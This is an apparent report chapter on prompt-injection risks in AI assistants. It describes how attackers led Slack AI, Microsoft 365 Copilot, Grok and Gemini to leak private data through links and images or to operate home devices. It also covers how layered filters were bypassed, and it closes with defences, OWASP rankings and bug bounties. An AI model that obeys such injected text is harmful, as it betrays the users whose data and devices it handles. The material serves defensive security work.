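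The automated program is far more dangerous because it could cost over 200 times as much as all the normal customers combined. A limit on each visitor's use would stop the simplest version of this attack. A company can also cap its total spending, but once a freeloader uses up the allowance, the bot stops working for everyone. In a check of live websites, Kaya and colleagues found that 37 of the 162 bots they could see were broken, and 13 of the 37 had run out of their OpenAI quota. They did not determine whether misuse or normal traffic had used it up.

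## Access to private data and the power to act

Eurostar's faulty chatbot did little harm partly because it had no connection to customer accounts. Many migrations add such a connection, because a general model is far more useful when it can look things up and act for the user.

Workplace search is a typical case. An older search tool lists the messages and files that contain the user's search terms, and the user chooses which to open. An assistant built on an instruction-following model searches the user's mail, files and chats for passages related to a question, copies the most relevant into the prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. With this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a stranger's email can end up in the same prompt as the user's private files, whereas in the older search it could at worst be a misleading result.

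Other products gain broader access or new powers in the same way. A button that summarized one email becomes an assistant that handles the whole mailbox, and a voice assistant with fixed commands becomes a model that selects which other programs to call.

### Three conditions for stealing data

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things an attacker needs at once to exfiltrate data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to content the attacker can control, and a way to communicate with the outside. Narrow products often lack at least one of them.

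| Product | Private data in reach | Text from strangers | Channel to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator for pasted text | Only the pasted text | Yes | No |
| Spam filter with two verdicts | The email | Yes | At most 1 bit per email, if the sender can see the verdict |
| Assistant for internal manuals, with no web access | Yes | Little or none | No |
| Mail assistant whose answers can include web links and images | The whole mailbox | Yes | Yes |

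The channel for sending data out is the easiest condition to overlook, since an assistant that cannot send email may still have one. If its answer contains a link, the link's address can carry data to whoever runs the site. An address with 100 characters, each chosen from 64 possibilities, holds 100 × log₂ 64 = 600 bits, enough for eleven 16-digit card numbers. A link sends the data only if the user clicks on it, but many programs load images automatically, so an image's address can send data without a click.

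A company can meet all three conditions without anyone deciding to. One team might connect the assistant to a mailbox, which contains messages from strangers, while another lets the assistant include pictures in its answers. Each feature is reasonable and wouldn't let an attacker steal data by itself, but the two together could.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a theft, because the model still has to follow the attacker's text. The conditions also cover only theft. An attacker can do other harm without access to private data, such as putting a false sentence in a summary or switching on somebody's boiler.

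### Slack AI, 2024

Slack AI answers questions about a company's messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) explains that it searched public channels, which are open to everyone in the company's workspace, and any private channels the person asking had access to.

Slack AI doesn't give users answers from channels they aren't allowed to read, but in August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could get around that rule by posting an instruction in a public channel. In the example, a colleague kept the access key for another service in a private channel and later asked Slack AI about it. Slack AI retrieved the attacker's post along with the key, and its answer contained a link that would send the key to the attacker if the colleague clicked it. The colleague didn't have to be a member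 of the public channel.

The attacker never gained permission to read the private channel. Slack AI used the colleague's permissions on the attacker's behalf, which made it a confused deputy. An older search tool would have shown the post and the key as two separate results.

SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings. It describes the attacker as an insider because posting in a public channel required an account in the same workspace. That requirement limited the danger, but PromptArmor pointed out that since August 14, six days before it published its findings, Slack AI had also been reading uploaded documents and Google Drive files. An outsider might then have needed only to write a document that an employee would upload. The attack was a proof of concept, with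 no known victims.

### EchoLeak

Attackers did not need an account to exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. The start-up Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to the official description, an unauthorized attacker could inject commands into Copilot and obtain information over a network.

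*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account, reports that Copilot searched the user's mailbox, stored files, internal company sites and Teams chat history to answer a question. Anyone could email an employee, and Copilot put email from outside into the same prompt as the company's own documents. Outsiders could therefore give Copilot instructions, though a company might have assumed that only employees could, since only they could open it.

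The attacker's email looked like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal material. The model then followed the email's instructions and put private information in its answer, formatted so that the employee's program transmitted it when displaying the answer. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organization made the model use data from inside it without the user's consent.

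Microsoft had tried to prevent such an attack with a classifier to detect injections, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule restricting the sites from which the page could load images. A determined attacker can work on one safeguard at a time and then reuse the finished attack, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is a poor guide to the risk. By that calculation, three independent safeguards that each stopped 90% of attacks would let through only one in a thousand. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

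EchoLeak is called a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to open a link or attachment, but the victim did have to use Copilot. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning email in the background. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, instead assume a victim who at least occasionally asks Copilot something, and the discoverers' account also depends on a question that leads Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email.

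This requirement protects people less than it may seem to. Suppose each question has a 2% chance of retrieving the attacker's email, and an employee asks ten questions on each of 20 working days. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one question retrieves it is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

Someone who works in accounts asks mostly about accounts, so real questions are not independent. But the attacker can wait, whereas a conventional phishing email often depends on one decision by the recipient.

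The attack could take only what was in Copilot's prompt: the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organization. One answer would not have leaked a whole mailbox, but it could have leaked the most sensitive of the retrieved passages, which would be serious if the question concerned salaries or a planned takeover.

Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, then found related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on June 11. Aim cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the process took unusually long, partly because the right teams at Microsoft had to learn about a new kind of vulnerability.

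Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's changes included removing some kinds of links and images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Those options go further because they remove one of the three conditions, but an assistant that ignores outside email can't use what a company's customers and suppliers send.

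EchoLeak was a proof of concept. Microsoft said in its notice that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its type in their title, but the term is accurate only in that the exploit targeted a real product.

Willison (2025), in a post on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, describes EchoLeak's underlying pattern as an extended version of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". EchoLeak showed that such an attack could work on a widely used assistant, from an ordinary email, without the user clicking anything. Gruss traced the weakness to the lack of a boundary between trusted and untrusted data, a problem that patching a link filter cannot fix.

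### Copilot and Grok in 2026

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get private data out of Copilot. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported in January that the security company Varonis had extracted a user's name, location and details from past chats. The attack required the user to click one link, and it continued after they closed the chat. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

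In June, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (Microsoft, 2026). Varonis had found three bugs that together exposed emails, calendar entries and files through the company search function, again after one click on a link. The Next Web notes that tools for blocking suspicious links were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored 6.5 out of 10, or medium, on the standard severity scale.

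A third disclosure followed on August 18, about eight months after Varonis had reported the problem. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) says the flaw affected both the personal and business versions of Copilot. United Nations University says it affected only the personal version. Microsoft, the better source on its own product, lists only Copilot Web in its advisory. The advisory gives a severity of 8.8, describes the flaw as fully mitigated and records no exploitation.

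Microsoft credits three people with finding the August flaw, including one from Varonis and one from Microsoft. If they found it separately, an attacker might have found it too.

The August attack could leave instructions in Copilot's long-term memory that survived a password change, a sign-out and a switch to another device, according to United Nations University. Changing the password, as people usually do when they suspect a break-in, would not have removed the attacker's instructions.

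Four public flaws in about fourteen months show that Microsoft's repairs closed particular routes of attack without ending the problem. This count isn't evidence that Copilot is less secure than its competitors, because Copilot is a popular target for researchers. Microsoft also publishes notices about flaws that customers don't have to fix themselves, which makes its record look worse than that of a company that published nothing.

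Two days after Microsoft's August notice, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) described a similar problem in Grok, xAI's assistant. The security company Adversa AI prepared a web page containing encrypted instructions. When a user asked Grok to summarize the page, Grok decrypted the instructions and followed them. According to Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, the researchers received the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and messages from that conversation.

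OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, classifies the case as directly linked to harm and mentions passwords. Gridinsoft's list does not include passwords, except any that a user had typed into the chat, and Gridinsoft calls the attack a controlled proof of concept. The OECD entry may combine details from two stories, since Ars Technica reported a stolen password in the Copilot case that week.

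Adversa told xAI about the flaw on June 3 and could still reproduce it on August 19. Gridinsoft found no public confirmation of a fix at that time. The delay matters more than it did for EchoLeak because attackers could read about the Grok flaw while it still worked, whereas Aim kept EchoLeak private until Microsoft had fixed it.

### Calendar invitations and home devices

An older voice assistant matches a spoken request to one of the actions its developers have written. If the user asks about tomorrow's meetings, it reads out their titles without treating them as instructions. Anyone within earshot can give the assistant a command, but a remote attacker cannot do so by sending a calendar invitation.

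Google has moved its voice assistant to Gemini. A central model now plans how to meet a request and passes each step to an agent for a particular service, such as Calendar, Gmail or Google Home. The model that processes a stranger's calendar invitation can therefore also operate the user's lights.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested what an attacker could do with that connection. They sent their own accounts invitations, emails and shared documents that contained instructions, then asked Gemini ordinary questions about their meetings, mail or files. They demonstrated 14 attacks across Gemini's web and mobile versions and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. In some, Gemini deleted calendar events or leaked emails. In others, it opened the windows of an apartment, switched on the boiler, or started a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

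Gemini did not need a camera tool of its own for the video call, because it could open Zoom, another program on the user's phone. A list of the assistant's built-in tools would therefore leave out some of what an attacker could make it do.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. Their method, adapted from a standard for car security, combines the worst damage an attack could do with a likelihood score. The likelihood score averages six factors, each rated from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks.

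| Factor | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | Little knowledge of computers | 3 |
| Opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | The user's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| Action by the user | A routine question about meetings | 2 |

The total is 16, so the average is 16 / 6 ≈ 2.67, which is above the method's threshold of 2.4 for "very likely". An opened window counts as severe damage because a burglar might climb in. Severe damage that is very likely counts as a very high risk.

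None of the six factors measures how often anyone attempts the attack, so the label "very likely" is misleading. The score shows that the attack takes few resources and is easy to carry out, which is useful for Google to know, but the 73% is not an estimate of how many users will suffer one. The researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts and in their own homes, so these too were proofs of concept.

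The researchers reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. Google later said it had added more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injections. It said all users had these protections before the paper came out. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its live products.

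Nassi and colleagues thought protections could lower the risks to between very low and medium, which would be a large improvement. In the example above, a confirmation step that lowered the last score from 2 to 0 would reduce the average only to 14 / 6 ≈ 2.33, and the risk from an opened window would fall from very high to high. To reach medium with the same damage, the average would have to be below 1.2, or a total of 7 or less. The lower ratings make sense only if the protections also make attacks much harder to prepare or reduce the damage they can do.

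Confirmation prompts help most when the requested action is one the user has reason to find surprising. Someone who asked about tomorrow's meetings will probably refuse a request to open the windows, but a request to open a meeting link would look much more natural. The BrowserOS flaw showed that an attacker can also try to influence the text a user reads before approving an action.

### Confidential email without an attacker

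Wider access can cause a failure even without an attack. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarized emails labelled confidential, despite the organizations' rules to keep Copilot away from them. *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (Freestone, 2026) attributes the problem to a code bug and reports that customers first raised it on January 21. The affected emails included legal memos, business agreements and health information.

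TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox. Incoming messages may still have been exposed, because sent replies often include earlier emails from the thread. Microsoft's notice, quoted by Windows Central, confirmed that Copilot was summarizing messages despite a sensitivity label and a data loss prevention policy, which limits where sensitive information may go.

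Microsoft said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorized to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). This is consistent with the other reports, since people can normally open their own drafts and sent mail. But permissions control which people may open an email, while a label and its policy can also control which software may process it. A law firm might let a lawyer read a client's letter and still forbid the use of an AI assistant to summarize it.

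Unlike EchoLeak and the other flaws, this one affected real customers' mail. Nobody has shown that an outsider obtained any of it, so the known harm is that Microsoft's software broke its customers' rules. This went on for about four weeks between the first reports on January 21 and Microsoft's public confirmation on February 18, and it may have started before customers noticed.

A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the software that selected what the model received. The fault also weakened protection against attacks, because companies label their most sensitive mail to keep it from Copilot in an attempt to remove the first of Willison's three conditions. While the rule was failing, an attacker with a working injection could have reached mail that a company believed Copilot could not access, and the company's settings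 would have looked correct.

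## Which security assumptions fail, and how often attackers exploit them

In the Copilot case, companies assumed that a label would keep confidential mail away from the assistant. Teams that migrate a product usually inherit assumptions like this from the older version without writing them down. The table lists seven, each with a case that refutes it.

| Assumption | Why it seemed safe before | Case that refutes it |
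|---|---|---|
| Content is inert | A spam filter only added up word weights | Text added to phishing pages made GPT-5 call some of them harmless |
| The model can do only its task | A translator had learned only from translations | Google Translate answered questions |
| Output stays within known bounds | A support bot chose from approved answers | Lenovo's bot returned code that ran in an employee's browser |
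| What people cannot see does not matter | A hidden word earned only its own weight | Hidden text changed the amount in all ten summaries of Forcepoint's test invoice |
| The component holds no secrets | A summarizer saw one document at a time | EchoLeak could extract internal documents through Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Tests passed once stay passed | The owner decided when to retrain | DPD's bot swore at a customer after a system update |
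| Attackers need technical skill | Copying a translator took millions of queries and some machine learning | A job applicant got a hidden instruction from TikTok |

Some of these assumptions were unreliable before any migration. Spammers could already influence a word-weighting filter by padding their messages, and they hid text from recipients long before language models existed. But a translator that answers questions and a support bot that writes code have security weaknesses that their fixed-function predecessors lacked.

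A general-purpose model can return values outside the format it was asked to use. Koide and colleagues show an answer in which GPT-5 put something other than true or false in the verdict field. The program that reads this field needs a rule for such values. Programmers of older two-way classifiers never had to write one, because those classifiers could return only two values.

Whether a component holds secrets depends on what the developers connect to it. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (Addison, 2026) describes ShadowLeak, a ChatGPT flaw that became known in September 2025 and that OpenAI has fixed. Hidden text in an email could make an agent with access to the user's mailbox leak sensitive information, without the user doing anything. Even a model without mailbox access may have descriptions of internal tools, company policies or a carelessly pasted password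 in its prompt. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, now treats all of this as one risk, hidden context exposure. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the prompt.

Test results also become outdated sooner than they used to. In the simulations that Litvak cites, people fell for 9% to 20% of phishing emails. With the worst prompts in Litvak's own tests, an email assistant missed more than 97%. The two sets of emails were different, so these rates are only loosely comparable, but a test of an earlier prompt would not have predicted a failure rate that high.

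Even if nobody edits anything, a clean test only limits how often the model can be failing. A model that fails 1% of the time passes 100 independent tests in a row with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The same model would fail about 10,000 times on a million messages. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) therefore describes indirect prompt injection as a problem that engineers can't solve once and then stop working on.

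The assumption that attackers need skill fails more clearly for mischief than for theft. The job applicant needed only a video, whereas Aim's researchers spent about three months on Copilot. Most injected instructions on the public web are copies. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) collected about 15,400 of them and found that 54 templates accounted for 95%.

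### A mail product with three new parts

Suppose a company sells a mail program and replaces its spam filter, translator and summarizer with three prompts to the same language model. The main attacker is an "external-content adversary", the term *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses for someone who controls material that the software will later process. For a mail program, that is anyone who knows a user's address.

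| | Spam filter | Translator | Summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the input? | Anyone, including every spammer | Foreign correspondents, some of them strangers | Anyone whose mail passes the filter |
| What can the model see? | One message | The text the user selects | The message and often the earlier thread |
| Where does the output go? | To the program, which picks a folder | To a reader who can't read the original | To a reader who may not open the original |
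| What does an error cost? | A delivered phishing email or a lost letter | A wrong date, sum or instruction | A false warning, a missed deadline or a leaked passage from the thread |

A rough calculation helps to rank them. Suppose attackers aim ten messages a month at each part, and every message fools the model.

| Part | Messages | Share whose effect reaches a user | Share of those users misled | Users misled per month |
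|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Translator | 10 | 0.5% | at most 100% | at most 0.05 |
| Summarizer | 10 | 10% | at most 100% | at most 1 |

The example uses 1% for the filter on the assumption that other checks, such as the sender's reputation, catch 99% of what the model misses. Microsoft's other layers did slightly better than that against the loan emails with invisible characters. The 10% is close to the bottom of the range that Litvak cites for people. The example also assumes that users translate one message in 200 and ask for a summary of one in ten. Nobody has measured how many readers believe a false translation or summary, so those two rows give upper limits.

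The summarizer is the most urgent of the three, even if only one reader in ten believes a false summary. The translator is second, with the filter close behind. Phishers have a strong reason to target the filter because every phishing email has to get past it. If they aimed 50 messages at it instead of 10, the filter would be as urgent as the translator. If the company also removed the other checks and let the model decide alone, the filter would become the most urgent.

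Those other checks probably protect the summarizer less, because an email aimed at it, like the one in Figueroa's Gmail attack, needs no link or attachment. Addison notes that the email only has to arrive, look dull and stay in the inbox.

The harm caused by an error could also widen the summarizer's lead. A summary based only on the attacker's own email can mislead the reader but has nothing private to leak. If the company adds the thread to the prompt and lets summaries include images, the summarizer meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel pairs those conditions with Meta's rule that an agent should meet no more than two of them in a session unless a person approves its actions. Fogel calls both ideas helpful for limiting damage but adds that researchers have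 shown attacks that work with only two conditions. The rule is therefore useful for quickly finding the most dangerous part of a product, but it can't reliably show that the rest is safe.

Looking at the three parts separately misses a case where a user translates a foreign email and then summarizes the translation. Because the summarizer's input comes from the company's own translator, a developer could easily treat it as trusted, even though a stranger wrote the original email.

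### What NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS add

A team can draw on existing lists of attacks. The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The team can check both for attacks it has forgotten, and people in different companies can use the same names for attacks.

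NIST's taxonomy deals separately with predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts, and generative AI. Padding a spam message and poisoning a filter's training data fall under predictive AI, while indirect prompt injection falls under generative AI. A spam filter that runs on a language model uses a generative model to sort mail, so its developers need to read both parts of the taxonomy.

The names are less useful for deciding what to fix first. All three parts of the mail product are open to indirect prompt injection, yet the calculation above put the summarizer far ahead of the filter. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say NIST and OWASP provide a practical vocabulary and categories of defence, but argue that developers also need to know where an attack enters, which trust boundary failed and what authority the model had.

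OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications has an appendix that matches each risk to entries in nine other frameworks. According to Invicti, these include ATLAS and two NIST documents on managing AI risk, but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks. The mapping saves work for a company that has to show an auditor it has covered a particular framework, but it doesn't help the company decide whether its summarizer should see the whole thread.

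OWASP's main list covers models that work as components inside an application, and a second list, first published in December 2025, covers models that act through tools. The mail company could use the main list for all three of its parts. Once the summarizer can also reply to or forward messages, the company needs the second list as well.

### What bug bounties pay for

A company's bug bounty rules indicate which of these failures it accepts as security flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI in their rules.

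Vendors whose rules covered AI flaws were much more likely to accept problems that resemble traditional security. They accepted model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers, in 90% of cases and prompt injection in 71%, but jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own safety rules, in only 27% and false statements by the model in 17%. The 71% represents at most 34 of the 264 vendors. Others may accept prompt injection under their general rules, but a researcher can't know that before reporting it. About two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included a promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules, compared with 18% of the policies that didn't mention it.

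Google has changed how its bug bounties treat prompt attacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists them among the discoveries that Google accepted in July 2025, while Meta limited its program to privacy and security issues such as the extraction of training data. According to a summary of SecurityWeek's report, Google's newer program treats prompt injection and jailbreaks as content issues, which users should report inside the product. The program still covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data, and SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $15,000 for data exfiltration from Google's main products.

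EC-Council University's *AI Bug Bounties* appears to contradict this by listing prompt injection as a target of Google's program, but only where it can lead to unauthorized actions or exposed data. Both descriptions are consistent with Google paying for what an attack achieves, regardless of the method. A researcher would then earn nothing for getting Google Translate to answer a question, but could earn thousands of dollars for getting Gemini to leak someone's mail. It is less clear whether a false warning in a Gmail summary would qualify, because it does harm only if the reader calls the phone number it gives.

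The program that OpenAI (2026) announced in March explicitly covers attacks in which third-party text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. An attack must work at least 50% of the time, and jailbreaks are out of scope. Anthropic, by contrast, has run a program asking researchers for jailbreaks that defeat one of its safeguards.

OpenAI's threshold saves its staff from investigating flukes, but it is high for a security rule. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, even though it would succeed about 100 times if sent to 1,000 people whose agents read it.

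These rules also affect which flaws get counted. If a vendor treats an injection as a content issue, or has no channel for reporting it, the flaw may never reach a public database.

### OWASP's vote against its own data

In August 2026, OWASP published the third version of its top ten risks for applications that use language models, and practitioners again voted prompt injection into first place. For the first time, OWASP compared the vote with recorded failures. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the project had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on the incidents alone.

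The vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. OWASP gave the data less weight because one unusual year could otherwise overrule hundreds of practitioners. But the weights alone don't explain why prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had averaged the ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, so its score would be at least

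0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure, second on the final list, as the one entry where the vote and the data fully agree. If it ranked second in both, its average rank would be 2, which would put it first on the list. So OWASP must have used something other than a plain average of ranks, such as the size of each entry's vote. Invicti also reports that prompt injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low count.

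That explanation is a "defense effect". Security teams work hard against prompt injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and the count understates a risk that companies are paying to contain. This is reasonable, because effective defenses can make exploits rare without removing the underlying risk.

A sceptic can reply that the same argument would defend the ranking of any risk on the list. If many incidents are taken as evidence that a risk is serious, and few as evidence that defences are working, no incident count could lower prompt injection's rank. The number may be low because few attackers bother with prompt injection, since ordinary phishing still works.

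Poor records are another possible cause of the low incident count. A vulnerability database lists a flaw once, whether it harmed a million people or, like EchoLeak, has no known victims, and it omits attacks that nobody noticed. Databases of AI harms have a different bias. Piao and colleagues examined 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, collected up to December 2024, and found that most concerned unsafe or offensive content. Bounty rules that exclude prompt injection lower the count further. These gaps make the data a weak argument against the vote, and they mean that the lack of recorded incidents is not evidence of good defences.

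If defences were the main reason for the low count, attempts should be common, and attacks should succeed more often where defences are weak. The laboratory results in earlier sections support the second prediction, since simple prompts and small models failed far more often. Scans of the web and email give partial evidence of how common attempts are outside the laboratory.

### What scans of the web and email found

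Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. More than half of the matches were innocent, such as those in articles about prompt injection. After checking the matches, they were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found the other injections through search services that index internet-connected machines. They searched those services only for the phrases, so the results can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

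Most people who wrote these instructions were not trying to harm a reader. Site owners put 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, often to disrupt or turn away software that copies their pages. In the whole collection, about 4,100 injections were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Another 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a person, including 48 that promoted job candidates. Only 13 were meant to steal data. About 70% of the injections in the collection were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

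The researchers then gave such pages to 13 models in 5,200 summarization trials. Smaller models followed the instruction up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

By these figures, the risk from random browsing is very low. An assistant that read 1,000 random pages a day would meet an injection about once in 124 days. If it obeyed 1% of the injections it met, it would obey one about every 34 years, and if it obeyed 8%, about every four years. Nearly all of those injections would be nuisances.

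But attackers can choose their targets. The study of real CVs in an earlier section implied that about one CV in 1,400 contained an instruction, nearly 90 times the rate for web pages. A job applicant has a reason to influence one particular reader, and so does a criminal who writes to a company's accounts department. The web search also relied on known phrases, so it would miss a new wording or a plain false claim, the kind of message that worked best against Koide's phishing detectors.

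Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive and reached a similar conclusion. It found mostly pranks, experiments, attempts to improve search rankings and requests to stay away. A small number were unsophisticated attempts to steal data, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or thousands.

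The security company Forcepoint also searched the web and found templates shared between sites. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, its researchers argue that this sharing suggests organized tools rather than isolated experiments. That could be true of some campaigns, but a popular joke or a recommended way to deter scrapers would spread the same way. Khodayari's figures on who wrote the text make jokes and scraper deterrents the more likely explanation for most of the copying.

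Email is a better place to look for criminals, but the counts there are less reliable. Addison reports that the number of Darktrace customers whose mail showed signs of possible prompt injection had risen by 90% since the company began monitoring in late 2025. Darktrace counted customers, not messages, and Addison concedes that the company can't always be certain about individual cases. Microsoft's search for invisible characters showed that such signals can be badly misleading.

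The largest recent collection of phishing emails also can't show how often they contain hidden instructions to a model. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) gathered 3.8 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. Because the study examines what recipients see, the researchers removed hidden text before the analysis, including any instructions to a model. Someone with access to the original messages could count those instructions.

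On this evidence, the sceptics are mostly right about how often attacks happen. Serious attempts were rare up to the middle of 2026, and defences can't explain why, since few people put data-stealing instructions on web pages even where nothing would have stopped them. The voters can still be right about priority, because a single successful attack on an assistant with access to a mailbox could do serious harm. OWASP's list is best read as a ranking of what deserves attention, and a company that uses it to predict next year's incidents will probably be wrong.

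The same data suggest that ordinary mistakes deserve more attention than they get. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or programs rely on, finished seventh on the list. Voters ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. The mail product's summarizer will probably mislead more people by accident than through an attack, at least for now.

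That balance could change quickly. Google expects attacks to grow as assistants gain more powers and criminals automate their work with AI. The October 2026 emails aimed at inbox assistants came after OWASP had finished its list. In July 2026, Microsoft began to detect prompt injection in some business customers' mail and to quarantine the clearest cases automatically (Microsoft, 2026). This filtering started too late to explain the low count in OWASP's data, but it gives Microsoft a total of blocked attempts. If Microsoft published that total and its false positive rate, outsiders could test whether defenses help keep the number of recorded attacks low.

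## Defences and what they cost

Microsoft's mail filter is meant to stop an injection before it reaches a model. A product team can also use a model that can do only one task, train a general model to ignore instructions from the wrong source, or assume that attackers will sometimes succeed and limit what they can do. Each choice reduces quality, speed or convenience, and how much depends on the product.

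### Training a model for one task

Language models learn to follow instructions in a late stage of training. Before that stage they are base models, which have only learned to continue text. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, turned base models into narrow products. The developer collects harmless examples of the input, such as news articles, and has an ordinary instruction-following model carry out the task on each one. The developer then trains the base model on the resulting pairs. The finished model needs no written instruction, so it receives only the article:

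ordinary product: answer = M(instruction + article)

Jatmo product: answer = F(article)

Model M is vulnerable to injection, but it helps only with the training data and never reads an attacker's text.

Piet and colleagues built Jatmo models for seven tasks, including translation, summarizing news and labelling toxic comments. They counted an attack as successful only if the model output a word the attacker had chosen and nothing else. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. The Jatmo models' output quality stayed within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. This definition of success excludes partial successes, but a manual check of 3,900 attacked news summaries found only four of them.

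*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, December 2025) tested the method on other base models with stronger attacks. The models summarized reviews of beauty products. An attack succeeded if the summary ended with a chosen word or, in half the attempts, gave what looked like the current date. Each model faced 144 attempts.

| Model | Attack success rate | Summary quality (ROUGE-L) |
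|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, trained for one task | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained for one task | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 4B, trained for one task | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained further on the same data | 100% | 0.88 |

ROUGE-L measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a summary's wording matches a reference. GPT-3.5 wrote the references, which gave the last model in the table an advantage, so the true gap in quality is probably smaller than it looks. Suri and McCrae conclude that better summarizers are easier to hijack. The three narrow models fit that pattern, but the two with the lowest attack rates differ by only two attempts out of 144.

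The experiment shows that base models learn more about instructions than Jatmo assumed, because the web pages they are trained on include tutorials and answers to people's requests. The GPT-3.5 result also supports a warning from Piet and colleagues that training a model for one task probably won't protect it if it already follows instructions. The translation-tuned models in the 2024 contest, which still answered about a quarter of the attacked questions, may have had the same problem.

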